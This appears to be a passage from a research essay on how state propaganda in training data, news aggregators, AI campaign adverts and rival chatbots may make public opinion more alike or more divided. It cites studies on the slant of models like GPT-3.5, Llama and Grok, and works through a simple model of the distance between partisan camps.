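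Commercial models show the pattern this mechanism predicts. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for questions that weren't about China. The study also covered 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to favour the government more in the local language than in English. Messing, who worked on the original study, repeated this with current models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

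Each piece of this evidence has other possible explanations. Ordinary Chinese writing may be friendlier to China than English writing even without state influence, and nobody could retrain a commercial model without the official text to see what changed. The Llama experiment makes the state's influence the most plausible explanation. But none of the six studies measured whether users changed their minds.

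This looks like a foreign broadcast, except that the audience can't identify the sender. Croats who listened to Serbian radio knew whose station it was, and some reacted against it. Someone who asks an American chatbot about Xi in Chinese has no sign that part of the answer came from a script written in Beijing. Waight and colleagues call this laundering. If backlash depends on recognising a hostile sender, laundered propaganda should provoke less of it and might shift opinion across its audience in the same direction. In the Llama experiment, the spillover was strongest in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

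The slant also differs by language, so a single dominant chatbot could unite opinion within each language community while moving the communities apart. This could matter most for small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web text in Uyghur. That figure isn't comparable with the 1.64 percent for Chinese, because it measures the output of state outlets, while the Chinese figure measures copied passages.

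Developers can reduce a government's influence on their models by filtering the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filtered Russian-language training data by topic, arguing that Russian law suppresses dissent so thoroughly that the remaining text on some subjects gives only the state's view. Such filtering also means that two models can differ on a subject like the war in Ukraine because their developers chose different sources.

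### A news feed that confirmed what television said

Russian news aggregators are an earlier example of algorithms passing on a state's agenda. *Making Sense of the News Under an Electoral Authoritarian Regime* (Alyukov, 2021) used focus groups to study how Russian television viewers followed the conflict with Ukraine. The less politically engaged viewers combined television with news aggregators, which collect headlines from many outlets. Because the aggregators carried much the same stories as television, these viewers took the match as a sign that television was accurate.

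People usually worry that a "filter bubble" will push people apart, because an algorithm shows each person more of what they already like. Alyukov calls the Russian version an "orchestrated filter bubble" because it reinforced the state's priorities instead of the user's. The few participants who were more engaged often found information that fitted their existing views. The same media system could therefore unite opinion among people who paid little attention to politics while leaving committed people divided.

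The Russian state could influence which outlets a news aggregator shows without writing its algorithm. Since 2017, Russian law has made large aggregators liable for false stories unless the stories come from registered media, so it is safer for aggregators to leave other outlets out. The state could control a chatbot that searches the web for news in a similar way. A user who asked the chatbot to check a television report might get the same report back in different words.

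Alyukov's evidence is what viewers in focus groups said about their habits. It doesn't include an audit of the aggregators or a measure of whether viewers' opinions converged, and the viewers who found the match between the aggregators and television convincing may have already trusted television.

### Rivals, open models and campaign adverts

People can choose between chatbots from several companies, except in countries that block them, and open-weight models make a monopoly harder to maintain. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. Within a month, the American company Perplexity released a version retrained to answer questions that Chinese rules keep the original from answering. But many people who build on an open model won't retrain it, so open models can also spread one state's slant to other companies' products.

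Political campaigns are rival senders too. In the November 2026 US midterms, they spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which was therefore at most about $62,000. About 90 percent of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups.

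These AI-generated adverts accounted for about 1.6 percent of spending on political advertising in the 2025–26 elections. The total was $12.06 billion, according to a count quoted in Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026).

The true share of adverts that use AI is probably higher. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, identified AI-assisted adverts through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI. It had found 33 by May and 164 by early September, when its release *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) called the total an undercount. An earlier release, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, explains that federal law doesn't require labels and that researchers catch obvious deepfakes more easily than subtle uses. By late October, the count had reached 220, and Republican-affiliated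 sponsors accounted for 88 percent of the spending, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). If Democrats mostly used AI in ways that are hard to see, these figures exaggerate how one-sided its use was.

The gap fits what people in the campaigns said. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Democrats, with few exceptions, weren't using AI in adverts, partly because of worries about privacy and jobs.

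Republicans made nearly all the AI adverts, but they didn't have a monopoly on persuasion because Democrats kept advertising by ordinary means. The adverts were also finished videos, so they lacked what is new about AI persuasion, the ability to converse with people. Republicans used AI to show opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Such a picture seems more likely to make viewers dislike a candidate than to change their minds about a policy.

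Republicans then suffered widespread losses. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the adverts hadn't worked. An election result can't establish that, because Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts. Future campaigns may look less like broadcasting. One Republican operative told Axios to expect AI agents that phone voters and try to persuade them.

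### When rival systems would divide people

One dominant AI system could make people's opinions more alike, while rival systems that partisans choose could divide opinion. If the rivals are trained similarly, though, they might still make opinions more alike. A simple calculation shows what separates these outcomes.

Suppose critics of a policy rate it 30 out of 100 and an equal number of supporters rate it 70. Also suppose each person's chatbot moves them a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's own position.

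| Arrangement | Position of critics' chatbot | Position of supporters' chatbot | Critics end at | Supporters end at | Distance between camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone uses AI | – | – | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| One system for everyone | 60 | 60 | 36 | 68 | 32 |
| Rivals, chosen by partisans | 20 | 80 | 28 | 72 | 44 |
| Rivals with similar training | 55 | 65 | 35 | 69 | 34 |
| One system that echoes each user | 30 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 40 |

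With *D* for the distance between the camps at the start, *G* for the distance between the positions of their chatbots and *w* for how far people move towards those positions:

distance afterwards = (1 − *w*) × *D* + *w* × *G*

The camps move apart only if *G* is larger than *D*, meaning that their chatbots disagree more than the camps themselves do. The number of companies doesn't matter in itself. If people picked at random between the chatbots at 20 and 80, the distance would fall to 32, just as it does with one system. And a single system would move the camps apart if it exaggerated each user's views. The formula leaves out backlash and assumes that both camps use AI equally.

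There is some evidence for each prediction. Fisher and colleagues, in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), had about 300 American Democrats and Republicans discuss unfamiliar political questions with chatbots, some of which had a partisan slant. People tended to move towards the chatbot's slant even when it went against their own party. This supports the prediction that one dominant system would consolidate opinion, although few people had firm views on the topics.

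The prediction that rival systems would divide people assumes that partisans will choose different systems and that those systems will disagree. Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied both assumptions in *@Grok Is This True?* (2025), using requests to check facts on the social network X. People who asked Grok leaned more Republican than people who asked Perplexity's chatbot, but the two chatbots flatly contradicted each other on only a minority of posts. In an experiment, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok. Partisans may therefore be choosing different systems even though those systems don't yet differ much.

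Other work suggests that rival models have a lot in common. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers to 30 political questions from 24 models. On most questions, respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues (2025), found that models from different companies often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. These studies support the prediction that rivals with similar training could still consolidate opinion. However, they measured what models write, not how it affects readers, and models with a similar style may still differ on politics.

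This suggests that *G* is currently smaller than *D* in the United States, so ordinary chatbot use there is more likely to narrow the gap between the parties than to widen it, provided the chatbots don't simply echo their users. The difference between countries may be growing, because Chinese systems are more favourable to China's government than their American rivals are, even when they answer in English.

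The American position could change quickly, because *G* depends on what developers choose to build. If Republicans come to see most chatbots as left-wing, there will be a market for one that isn't, as there was for Fox News. Training a model from scratch is expensive, but developers can adjust an existing one for little money. Waight and colleagues needed only 6,400 articles to shift the answers of a small open-weight model, and many newspapers, churches and political parties have larger archives than that.
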